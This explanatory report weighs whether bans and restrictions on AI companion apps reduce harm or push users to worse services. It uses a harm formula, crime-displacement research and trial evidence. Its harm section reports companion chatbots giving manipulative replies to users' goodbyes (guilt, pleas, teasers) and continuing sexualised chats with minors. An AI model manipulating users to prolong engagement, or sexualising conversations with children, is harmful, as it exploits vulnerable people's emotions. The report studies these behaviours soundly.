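# Do bans on AI companion platforms reduce harm or displace users?

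## Restrictions on AI companions so far

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing friendship, romance or role-play. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose. Replika, from the American company Luka, lets users set up an avatar and choose its role, such as friend, partner or mentor. Other people form the same kind of attachment to a general assistant like ChatGPT, which is a companion too when used this way. Since early 2023, regulators, legislators and the companies themselves have closed or cut back a number of these services, mostly out of worry about children and emotionally vulnerable adults. Whether this leaves people safer is disputed, because a person who loses one companion can look for another.

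Large Chinese technology companies closed their AI companion services in the summer of 2026, as Fu (2026) reported in *‘I still miss him’*. One user, 24-year-old Li Linlin, lost an AI boyfriend after exchanging about 700,000 words with him over two years. Other people in China talk to AI recreations of relatives who have died.

Use on this scale is probably rare, but the market is large. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) scanned 110 companion platforms and estimated their traffic at 1.1 to 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide ("parasocial" describes a one-sided emotional bond). The UK accounted for 46 to 91 million of those visits, compared with 67.3 million a month for Instagram in early 2025. Visits overstate the number of users, since one daily user makes about thirty a month. The average session lasted only 3.5 minutes, so if each visit is one session,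 UK users spent about 2.7 to 5.3 million hours a month on these platforms. Platforms for romance and sex drew 44% of UK visits and 30% of visits worldwide. The study also found that general assistants dominate companion use, so a restriction that covers only dedicated apps misses most of the activity. The figures date from July 2025, before the largest restrictions took effect.

### Hosted services, local models and age checks

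Nearly every AI companion that regulators have acted on so far is a hosted service. The model runs on the operator's servers, so the operator can filter the replies, change the character or switch it off. A regulator can fine the operator or order it to stop.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its responses, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. Some operators use open-weight models to power hosted companions. A user can also run one on a home computer, as a local model. No company then handles the conversation, so nobody can moderate it and no order to an operator can end it.

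Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating how old a user is. Methods range from weak ones, such as accepting whatever birth date the user types, to strong ones, such as requiring an identity document. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects platforms under new US rules to rely on driver's licences, passports, facial scans and estimates from a user's activity, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Stronger checks are harder to fool, but they also require adults to hand over more personal information. Some people will circumvent a check, meaning they keep using the restricted service, by giving a false age or using a VPN, software that makes a connection appear to come from another country.

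### Five kinds of restriction

A restriction is any measure that removes or limits a companion service. A ban is a restriction that takes away access for everyone or for one group.

| Kind | What users lose | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | The whole service, for everyone | Soulmate, September 2023 |
| Age bar | Access to companion chat, for users below a set age | Character.AI, under-18s, November 2025 |
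| Feature removal | One thing the companion could do | Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 |
| National rule | Whatever the rule forbids, and sometimes the whole service if the operator would rather close than comply | China's Interim Measures, July 2026 |
| App-store removal | New downloads and updates | Talkie, Apple's US store, December 2024 |

App-store removal is usually the mildest of the five. Talkie, a role-play app from the Chinese company MiniMax, disappeared from Apple's US store, and the company cited technical reasons. People who have already installed an app can generally keep using it after its removal, so the measure mainly slows the arrival of new users.

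These kinds of restriction overlap in practice. China's rule governs how companion services behave, but several operators responded by shutting down completely. New York's law, which applies in only one state, in effect removes features for under-18s and requires an age check on entry. Italy's action against Replika does not fit the table well, because one regulator applied a general privacy law to one company.

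### The main cases, 2023 to 2027

Italy was the first country to restrict an AI companion. On 2 February 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order, effective on receipt, that limited the processing of Italian users' personal data by Luka, the developer of Replika. According to the legal news site JD Supra, press reports about risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people prompted the order. The Garante found that Replika, an app for people over 17, had no age verification. The order amounted to a ban because a hosted chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, refers to the order in a notice as a blocking of the app.

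Early in the same month, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Travis Butterworth, who had been in a relationship with an avatar named Lily Rose for three years and considered them married, found that it now rejected every advance. Reuters reported his account in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Kitco, 2023), in which Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that Replika no longer allowed adult content. The timing alone does not establish that the Italian order caused the removal, and the order applied only to Luka's users in Italy. In late March, after an outcry, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version, as Tong reported for Reuters. The restriction therefore lasted about seven weeks for existing customers, and people who joined later did not get the option to switch back.

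The Italian case continued into 2025, when the Garante fined Luka 5 million euros and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained Replika's underlying model. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice, the grounds for the fine were that Luka had identified no legal basis for its data processing until the day of the 2023 order and that its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects. When the Garante announced the fine, a court challenge to it was pending.

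Soulmate, a smaller companion app, shut down completely in September 2023. Its users had about a week's warning, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Syracuse University puts the number of people affected in the thousands; Jaime Banks, a researcher there, surveyed 60 of them about the loss. The case is useful evidence because users could not get around a full shutdown, so they all had to give up AI companions or find another one.

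Character.AI lets users talk to characters that other users have made. By late 2025 it faced several lawsuits from parents, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, and the US Federal Trade Commission was examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affected children. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat with characters by 25 November. It would first limit them to two hours a day, reduce that limit over the following weeks, and introduce an age-assurance system to sort users into age groups (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

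No law required Character.AI to impose its age bar. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that commemorates a girl who took her own life at 14, told the BBC that the company appeared to be acting before regulators forced it to. Whether an age bar is voluntary affects where users might go, because when one company acts alone, its competitors remain open to the same teenagers.

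China has restricted AI companions nationwide. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other central bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services (the law firm Latham & Watkins's translation), effective 15 July. According to Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, the measures apply to services for the public in China that simulate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Providers are liable if they do not comply. Among other things, the measures forbid content that manipulates users' feelings to lead them into questionable decisions, and services may not aim to replace social interaction. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all chose to shut down companion services. Although the companies had more than three months between publication and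 the effective date, Fu reports that Li never got to say goodbye.

New York's law is the newest of the five. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. It bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with under-18s. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists examples including claiming to be a real person with emotions, suggesting an actual relationship with the child, flattering the child, and encouraging secrecy. The state attorney general can sue, and the possible penalties include damages and the closure of the chatbot. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

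The New York law reaches well beyond children and companion apps. It defines a covered companion as a generative AI system that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026), and it exempts only narrow tools such as customer-service bots that cannot stray from their subject. On a plain reading, this covers the general assistants where Qian and colleagues estimate most companion use happens. The prohibition also protects any user whose age the company has not checked. An adult who declines the age check should therefore get the same limited version as a child, which will give some adults a reason to look for another service.

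### Laws in force and laws in progress

Twelve US states had passed companion laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The California and Hawaii laws and an earlier New York law were already in effect, and nine more will take effect in 2027. Most of these laws are milder than New York's S9051B. They usually require that a chatbot disclose that it is an AI, that the operator have a procedure for users in crisis, and that minors get extra safeguards.

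Congress has moved more slowly. The bill closest to a ban is the GUARD Act, which would stop companies from providing minors with chatbots that simulate relationships or emotional interaction. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups and privacy advocates have called the bill's wording too broad. On 29 June the House passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It calls for parental controls on AI chatbots but would still let minors use companions. On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills, at least one of which deals with AI chatbots. The two chambers still have to settle their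 differences, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

None of these bills had become law by mid-November, when senators were hoping to pass online safety legislation as part of the annual defence bill. The measure they had attached to it concerns lawsuits over child sexual exploitation, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, mentions no companion ban in the bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

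A federal law could also weaken the state rules. The KIDS Act would let states keep stricter laws, but a Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on the final wording, it might override New York's restriction.

Australia and the UK have both started by regulating content, and neither has banned companions for a whole age group. In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that took effect in March 2026. The codes cover companion chatbots and require operators to use age assurance to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors. Parliament wrote the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for services where users share content with one another, which left some one-to-one chatbots outside it. In February 2026, the British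 government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

### Two claims about what restrictions do

Supporters of these measures argue that if long, intimate conversations with a chatbot harm some users, especially children, then fewer such conversations mean less harm, even if some users get round the rules. In the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, AI safety researcher Nomisha Kurian called Character.AI's age bar "a sensible move", saying it separates creative play from more personal and emotionally sensitive exchanges.

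The rival claim is that users who still want a companion after a restriction will move to operators with weaker safeguards or to unmoderated local models. Total harm could then rise even if use of the restricted service fell to zero. The social media commentator Matt Navarra warned in the same BBC report that teenagers might leave Character.AI for "less safer alternatives".

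## How to work out the net effect of a ban

A ban can lead some people to stop using AI companions and others to switch to more harmful alternatives. Whether total harm falls depends on how many people do each and how much worse the alternatives are.

In drug policy, MacCoun and Reuter (2001) defined total harm as the harm per use, times the uses per person, times the number of users. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in a US Institute of Medicine report on tobacco, uses this formula as its framework. By this measure, a policy can cut the number of users and still raise total harm if each remaining use becomes dangerous enough. For a ban on an AI companion service, the formula also needs to include any harm the ban itself causes.

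### The sum for existing users

The calculation starts with all the hours that people spent on a service before it closed to them. A share c of those hours continues on the service because some users circumvent the ban. A share m moves to another companion service or to a local model, and a share q stops. Every hour falls into one of these groups, so c + m + q = 1.

Now count the harm of one hour on the old service as 1. A circumvented hour still does 1 unit of harm. An hour that moves does r units, where r is the relative harm of the new service: r = 2 means twice as harmful per hour, and r = 0.5 means half as harmful. An hour that stops does s units, the harm of whatever the person does instead, which might be nothing if they sleep and something if they gamble. Finally there is L, the loss harm, meaning the distress of losing the companion. L is a fraction of the harm that the old service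 would have done over the same period. Adding these up gives:

harm after the ban ÷ harm before = c + r·m + s·q + L

The ban helps existing users, taken together, when the result is below 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for r gives the break-even relative harm, above which the ban does more harm than good:

break-even r = (1 − c − s·q − L) / m

Since 1 − c = m + q, the break-even also equals 1 + (q·(1 − s) − L) / m, where q·(1 − s) is the harm avoided when people stop and L is the harm of the loss. If L is larger than q·(1 − s), the break-even is below 1, and the ban does net harm even when everyone who moves finds an equally safe service. If L is zero, the break-even depends only on s and the ratio of stopping to moving, so circumvention weakens a ban but cannot make it backfire.

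That last result assumes that an hour of use by someone evading the ban is no more harmful than an hour of ordinary use. This may be wrong for children, because a 15-year-old who passes as an adult may also escape the filters that the service applies to minors.

### An invented example

Suppose that of every 100 hours before a ban, 10 continue through circumvention, 50 move to other services and 40 stop, and that people replace the stopped hours with something harmless. These made-up numbers give c = 0.1, m = 0.5, q = 0.4 and s = 0. With no loss harm, the break-even r is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If the new services are 1.5 times as harmful per hour as the old one, total harm falls by 15%, to 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85 of its level before the ban. If they are twice as harmful, total harm rises by 10%, to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 times that level.

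A loss harm of 0.05 lowers the break-even to 1.7. If people also replace the stopped hours with something half as harmful as the companion (s = 0.5), the break-even falls to 1.3.

The length of the period matters too, because loss harm probably comes mostly at the start, while the other terms continue for as long as people would have kept using the service. If the distress equals 60% of one month's harm from the old service, then over a year L = 0.05 and the break-even is 1.7, as before. Over the first month alone, L = 0.6 and the break-even is 0.6, so the ban could look harmful even if everyone had moved somewhere safer. A four-week study and a year-long study could therefore give different results for the same ban and both be correct.

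The formula assumes that the old service did harm on balance. If a companion helped someone, there is no net harm to take a fraction of, so the gains and losses have to be added up directly. The formula also covers only the hours that the ban affects. Under a national rule, people who already used a non-compliant service can carry on as before, so the effect on the whole market is smaller than the effect on the services that obeyed.

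### People who have not started yet

Future users need a separate calculation because they have no companion to lose, which makes L zero. Suppose a service shuts down completely, a share f of the people who would have joined it never start using any companion, and the rest start elsewhere. Harm among these would-be users falls when (1 − f)·r is below 1. For harm to fall, more than half of the would-be users must never start if the alternatives are twice as harmful (r = 2), and more than three quarters if they are four times as harmful (r = 4).

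Tobacco researchers apply the same trade-off in reverse. *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* (Franck, Filion and colleagues, 2016) describes a "risk/use equilibrium", in which a product that is 90% less dangerous needs ten times as many users to do the same damage.

A ban can therefore increase harm to existing users and still reduce it for future ones. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for two years knows what they want and has a strong reason to look for a replacement. A newcomer might have tried the app only because a friend had it or it came up in an app store, and may never search for an obscure alternative. In the invented example with r = 2, harm to existing users rises by 10%. If 60% of would-be users never start, harm among future users is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of what it would have been, a fall of 20%. The ban then reduces total harm if,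 without it, future users would have suffered more than half as much harm as existing users.

A ban can also increase harm. If the banned service was the best-moderated one and its rivals advertise heavily, f may be small, and newcomers then start on something worse. With r = 2 and f = 0.3, harm among them rises by 40%. Under an age bar, some of the people counted in f will start at 18 instead of 14. That delay still helps if companions do more harm to younger users.

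New users can determine the net effect. *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use* (Soneji, Sung and colleagues, 2018) modelled the effect of one year's e-cigarette use in the United States, counting existing smokers and young non-smokers separately. It estimated that e-cigarettes would lead 2,070 more adult smokers to quit for good, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and 168,000 more young people to become daily smokers, for a net loss of about 1.5 million years of life. The loss was similar whether e-cigarettes were assumed to be 95% less harmful than cigarettes (1.51 million years) or 50% less harmful (1.6 million).

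*Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products* criticises Soneji and colleagues' model for assuming that only smokers who had tried to quit in the past year would switch. The model's figure for newcomers also comes from comparing young people who had tried e-cigarettes with those who had not, and the first group may have been more likely to smoke anyway. Even if these objections overturn the model's net result, they don't invalidate the method of counting switchers and newcomers separately.

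### Why some people stop instead of moving

The claim that a ban only moves users elsewhere assumes that q is close to zero. Criminologists have argued over the same assumption for decades, because critics of locks, cameras and patrols say these measures only push crime elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement.

Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, trace the assumption of complete displacement to theories in which an offender's motivation fixes the amount of crime, so that blocking one opportunity changes only where or how it happens. In routine activity theory, the amount of crime depends just as much on the supply of suitable targets and the presence of people to guard them. Rational choice theory, which falls in between, predicts that people will switch if the alternative offers roughly the same benefits without much more risk or effort. Cornish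 and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, call the opportunities, costs and benefits attached to each kind of crime its "choice-structuring properties", which a substitute has to match.

Vehicle theft provides an example of each outcome. When Germany began fining motorcyclists who rode without helmets, a thief without a helmet became conspicuous, and motorcycle thefts fell. Car thefts rose only slightly and bicycle thefts declined. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither a car nor a bicycle offers the thrill of a motorcycle, and that cars are also harder to steal. When England required steering locks on new cars from 1971, thefts of new cars fell to a third, but the risk to older cars without locks almost doubled. Older cars were plentiful and nearly as good as new ones to a thief.

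Both situations occur with AI companions. A person who wants a flirtatious chatbot and doesn't much mind which one has many alternatives, like the English car thief, since Qian and colleagues counted 110 platforms. A person who wants one particular character, with its memory of years of conversation, cannot get it anywhere else. We can't predict from the theory whether such a person would give up or put great effort into rebuilding the character on another service.

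Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, reviewed 55 studies and concluded that the most likely form of displacement is the one that takes the least effort. This suggests that most people who switch after a companion ban will pick a similar app they can install in a minute, and fewer will set up a local model. An estimate of r should therefore give most weight to the easy alternatives, even if the worst ones attract more attention.

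The evidence on crime displacement is fairly encouraging. Of Hesseling's 55 studies, 22 found no displacement and 33 found some, but none found that all the crime had moved. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that reduce the opportunity for crime. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, 26% of the 572 tests for side effects in these evaluations detected displacement. In the 13 studies that allowed a full comparison, displacement was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

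The 26% is the share of tests that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved, so it can't be used as m in the formula. Researchers can also miss displacement. If some burglars turn to robbery and others to fraud, the rise in each may be too small to see, and Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease's warning that "even total displacement would be undetectable".

There is also reason to expect more displacement online. Nearly half of the 572 tests looked for crime that had moved to another place, and distance and unfamiliar streets deter offenders from moving. Distance doesn't hinder companion users, and in most places an adult who switches apps breaks no law. Adult websites are a closer comparison, and *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) found that only about 10 of every 100 hours stopped. Crime research is good evidence that q is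 above zero, but not of how large it is.

### Diffusion of benefits

A measure sometimes reduces crime beyond the places, people or offences it targets. Clarke and Weisburd call this "diffusion of benefits", the reverse of displacement. Guerette and Bowers found it in 27% of the tests they reviewed, about as often as they found displacement.

A crime prevention measure can reduce offending beyond its direct targets through deterrence, when offenders overestimate their risk. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet because children did not know which buses had cameras. The effect can also come from discouragement, when the reward no longer seems worth the effort. On one British housing estate, the authorities removed coin-fed gas and electricity meters only from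 homes that had already been burgled. Burglary fell across the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

With companions, deterrence would act mainly on operators. A company that sees a rival fined may tighten its own service before anyone orders it to. A company under an order may also change its service in countries the order does not cover, as Luka may have done with Replika in 2023. Discouragement would act on users, some of whom may decide after one shutdown that a new companion is not worth months of getting acquainted. Either effect would reduce harm on services the ban does not cover. The formula omits these reductions, so it will understate the ban's benefit wherever they occur.

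### When the heaviest users are the ones who move

Averages can obscure what happens to the people who matter most. In another invented case, a service has 90 light users who spend an hour a week on it and 10 heavy users who spend 21 hours. After a ban, every light user stops and every heavy user moves. A survey would show that 90% of users had stopped, and putting q = 0.9 and m = 0.1 into the formula gives a break-even r of 10. But the heavy users accounted for 210 of the 300 weekly hours, so measured in hours, q is 0.3, m is 0.7, and the break-even r is about 1.4.

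Counting hours is still not enough if some hours do more harm than others. If an hour a week harms nobody, all the old harm was among the heavy users. Because they all moved, the ban would increase harm whenever r is above 1. The safest method is to do the calculation separately for each group, with its own values of c, m, q, r, s and L, and weight each result by that group's share of the old harm.

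Use of online services is often uneven. Brown and colleagues found that, among devices that visited adult sites, the heaviest third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the lightest third 0.13 minutes. Heavy users may also be more likely to move to another service after a ban. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects addicted and career offenders to switch to other crimes and casual offenders to stop, and gambling regulators worry about losing their heaviest players to offshore sites.

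But even committed people do not always move. Hesseling describes interviews with 128 imprisoned burglars. Among those who had ever had to abandon a burglary, 43% said they went elsewhere and 41% said they gave up, at least for a time. In a similar Dutch study, 72% chose another house. Hesseling warns against applying such rates to offenders in general, since casual ones probably give up more readily, but the interviews give a rough idea of how the most determined offenders behave.

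### What data each term needs

| Term | Data that would measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| c, m and q | Records that follow the same people across every service, before and after the ban | Local models produce no web traffic to record |
| r | Harm per hour among similar people on the old and new services | People who move differ from people who stay |
| s | How people spend the hours that they used to spend with a companion | Few records cover life offline |
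| L | Distress before and after the loss, compared with people who lost nothing | Researchers rarely have a baseline from before a sudden closure |
| f | How many people start using companions in places with and without a ban | The answer takes years to appear |

Site traffic alone is not enough to estimate c, m and q. If visits to one service fall and visits to another rise, the same people may have moved or different people may have arrived. VPN use also makes comparisons between states less reliable. Brown and colleagues addressed these problems with a panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose devices carry tracking software. The panel records each device's home location separately from its connection, so it still captures VPN visits. However, it misses private browsing and includes no minors' devices, though most companion restrictions aim to protect minors.

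Evidence about L has begun to appear. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) compares trends in what users express, including loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, before and after disruptions to several companion services. Its method can detect a jump in distress, but estimating L from that jump would also require measuring, on the same scale, the harm the service was doing before the disruption.

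Relative harm is probably the hardest term to estimate, because operators hold most of the data on hosted services and nobody has data on local models. But the estimate often doesn't need to be precise. If the other terms put the break-even at 1.2, modest evidence that the alternatives are worse is enough to count against a ban, whereas at 5 the alternatives would have to be far worse.

The terms also affect one another. *Principles of Harm Reduction* warns that making a product safer can attract more users, and by the same logic, alternatives that people know to be dangerous should attract fewer. So m may fall as r rises, and an estimate that raises r while holding m fixed will tend to overstate the damage. This effect depends on users recognising the danger, which a lonely 14-year-old may not do.

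## How much harm companion use does

A ban can prevent only the harm that companions cause. Research on that harm is strongest on mild effects in adults and weakest on the severe events involving children that prompted many of the restrictions. Evidence on suicide, self-harm and sexual content involving minors comes mainly from lawsuits, case reports and online posts. Researchers have run randomised trials to look for two milder harms, dependence on a chatbot and withdrawal from people. Some apps also send manipulative replies that make it harder to end a conversation. A ban also removes benefits, chiefly relief from loneliness, creative play, and support for people who have nobody else to talk to.

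### Suicide, self-harm and sexual content

Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) report in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* that lawsuits in 2024 and 2025 linked the suicides of two minors to role-play with AI characters. In the 2024 Character.AI case, they say, the teenager's fantasy role-play with a *Game of Thrones* character extended into deeply personal matters. For the other death they cite a news report about ChatGPT, so the claims concern general assistants as well as dedicated companion apps.

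The claims in lawsuits over teenagers' deaths are allegations. A complaint gives one side's account, and a settlement ends the case without testing that account in court. Even a full transcript may not show whether a chatbot contributed to a death, because a teenager who is already in distress has more reason to confide in one.

We also can't learn from lawsuits how often such events happen, and trials are too small to measure it. Suppose, for illustration, that companion use causes one severe event a year for every 10,000 users. Character.AI, which has more than 20 million monthly users, would then have about 2,000 events a year. The two largest trials described below followed about 3,000 adults in total for four weeks, so at that rate they had roughly a 2% chance of including even one event. A trial could therefore find no average harm even if companion use caused many severe events.

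Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, looked for signs of suicidal thinking on a larger scale. They collected the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika community. They matched these users with similar people who had posted in communities about assistants such as ChatGPT, in communities about voice assistants, or in neither. They then used software to estimate what share of each person's posts resembled posts from forums on suicide, loneliness or depression.

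The share of posts resembling those on a suicide forum rose 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more among Replika users than in each comparison group. For loneliness, the extra rise was 0.4 to 0.6 points. The relative differences are much larger, at 28% to 52% for suicidal language and 63% to 106% for loneliness, probably because few posts fit either pattern to begin with.

This evidence is suggestive, but three things weaken it. The software measured language, and someone who joins a community where people discuss their feelings may write more about loneliness without being lonelier. A person's first post about Replika divides the "before" and "after" periods, but they may have posted long after they began using it, perhaps at a low point. And the posts that Yuan and colleagues used to find these users begin in January 2023, a month before Luka removed erotic role-play, so some of the rise may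 reflect distress at losing a companion rather than the effect of having one.

Evidence on sexual content comes largely from what people choose to report. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers and found complaints about companions drifting into unwanted romantic or sexual roles. It also cites studies of chatbots that continued sexualised conversations after users said they were minors. This evidence establishes that the problem exists, but it can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the researchers selected posts by keywords for attachment and distress.

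Parents and teenagers describe the risks of AI companions differently. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' communities on Reddit with 139 from parents' communities. Parents raised sexual content as a risk in 47% of their posts and teenagers in 6%, although 25% of the teenagers' posts discussed romantic or sexual use. Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents notice explicit messages because they stand out in a chat log. Teenagers may also play down the risk, or see as harmless what an adult would not. Teenagers raised attachment and dependence more often than any other risk, in 19% of their posts, close to the parents' 16%.

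### Dependence and withdrawal from people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The personal prompts imitated conversations with a companion, for example by asking the chatbot to help the participant reflect on what they were most grateful for.

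Participants ended the month very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less with other people. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out that holidays or the season caused both changes.

More worryingly, people in the trial who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with −0.05 for socialising, 0.04 for compulsive use and 0.03 for loneliness. But the researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so some may have talked more because their month was going badly. They did randomise the topic, and personal conversations left people a little lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot.

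Participants also used the chatbot far less than committed companion users do. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 27.7, while Character.AI has reported an average of 75 minutes a day, according to Blake and colleagues. Most participants had not sought out a companion, either. All participants received $100 for taking part, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a related paper on the same project.

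Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came closer to testing companionship itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made five versions of an open-weight model, with behavior ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. To do this, they used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens one trait by a set amount. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

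Warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out more than a small average effect over one month.

Attachment changed more. People who talked to a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, each by about six points on a 100-point scale, but their enjoyment of the chats declined. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, the estimate was one in 11, or about 90 extra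 cases per 1,000 people. The pattern is based on a month of ratings and is not a clinical diagnosis.

Participants who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the politics group was better off. This second comparison is weaker because Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the one-off and month-long studies. If it holds, emotional chats in their trial did not worsen emotional health, but took up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

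A smaller trial compared a real companion app with an activity that involved no AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). That counts against the idea that companions are habit-forming for the average person who tries one, but a trial of 183 people provides little evidence about atypical users.

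### Manipulative goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges, then sent a scripted goodbye and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two coders judged whether each reply used one of six manipulative tactics, including guilt about leaving too soon, pleas not to abandon the chatbot, and hints that the user would miss something.

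The rate of manipulative replies was 59.0% on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. These five average 37.4%, the widely quoted figure. Including the sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish that produced none, lowers the average to 31%. A user displaced from Character.AI to PolyBuzz would meet such replies about twice as often. Flourish's result suggests that operators can offer a companion without manipulative replies.

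The 37.4% is a share of goodbyes, and most conversations do not contain one. In three other sets of chat logs, De Freitas and colleagues found that people said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations. If companion users say goodbye as often, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. Heavy users probably see more, because goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over 50% of conversations at some of the longest lengths.

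To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Some received a neutral farewell and others a manipulative one. The most effective reply was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. It raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60, which appears to be the basis for the paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement. Further time in the chat rose from 16 seconds to 98.

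People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. An extra 80 seconds is a small harm in itself, but the experiment covered only one goodbye to an unfamiliar chatbot, so it cannot show how hundreds of such replies affect someone who already feels attached. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app, which may limit how long operators can profit from these tactics.

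### What users gain

De Freitas also led the main experiments on whether companions relieve loneliness, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one, participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after talking to either the chatbot or a person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing felt lonelier.

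In a second experiment, participants repeated the chats daily for a week. Loneliness fell by about 6 points on average during a session, and afterwards it was significantly lower than in a control group on four of the seven days. It also declined from day to day at about the same pace in both groups, which is consistent with each chat bringing temporary relief that did not build up. In a third experiment, with 1,381 people, a caring companion chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1, mostly because people felt that the companion had heard them.

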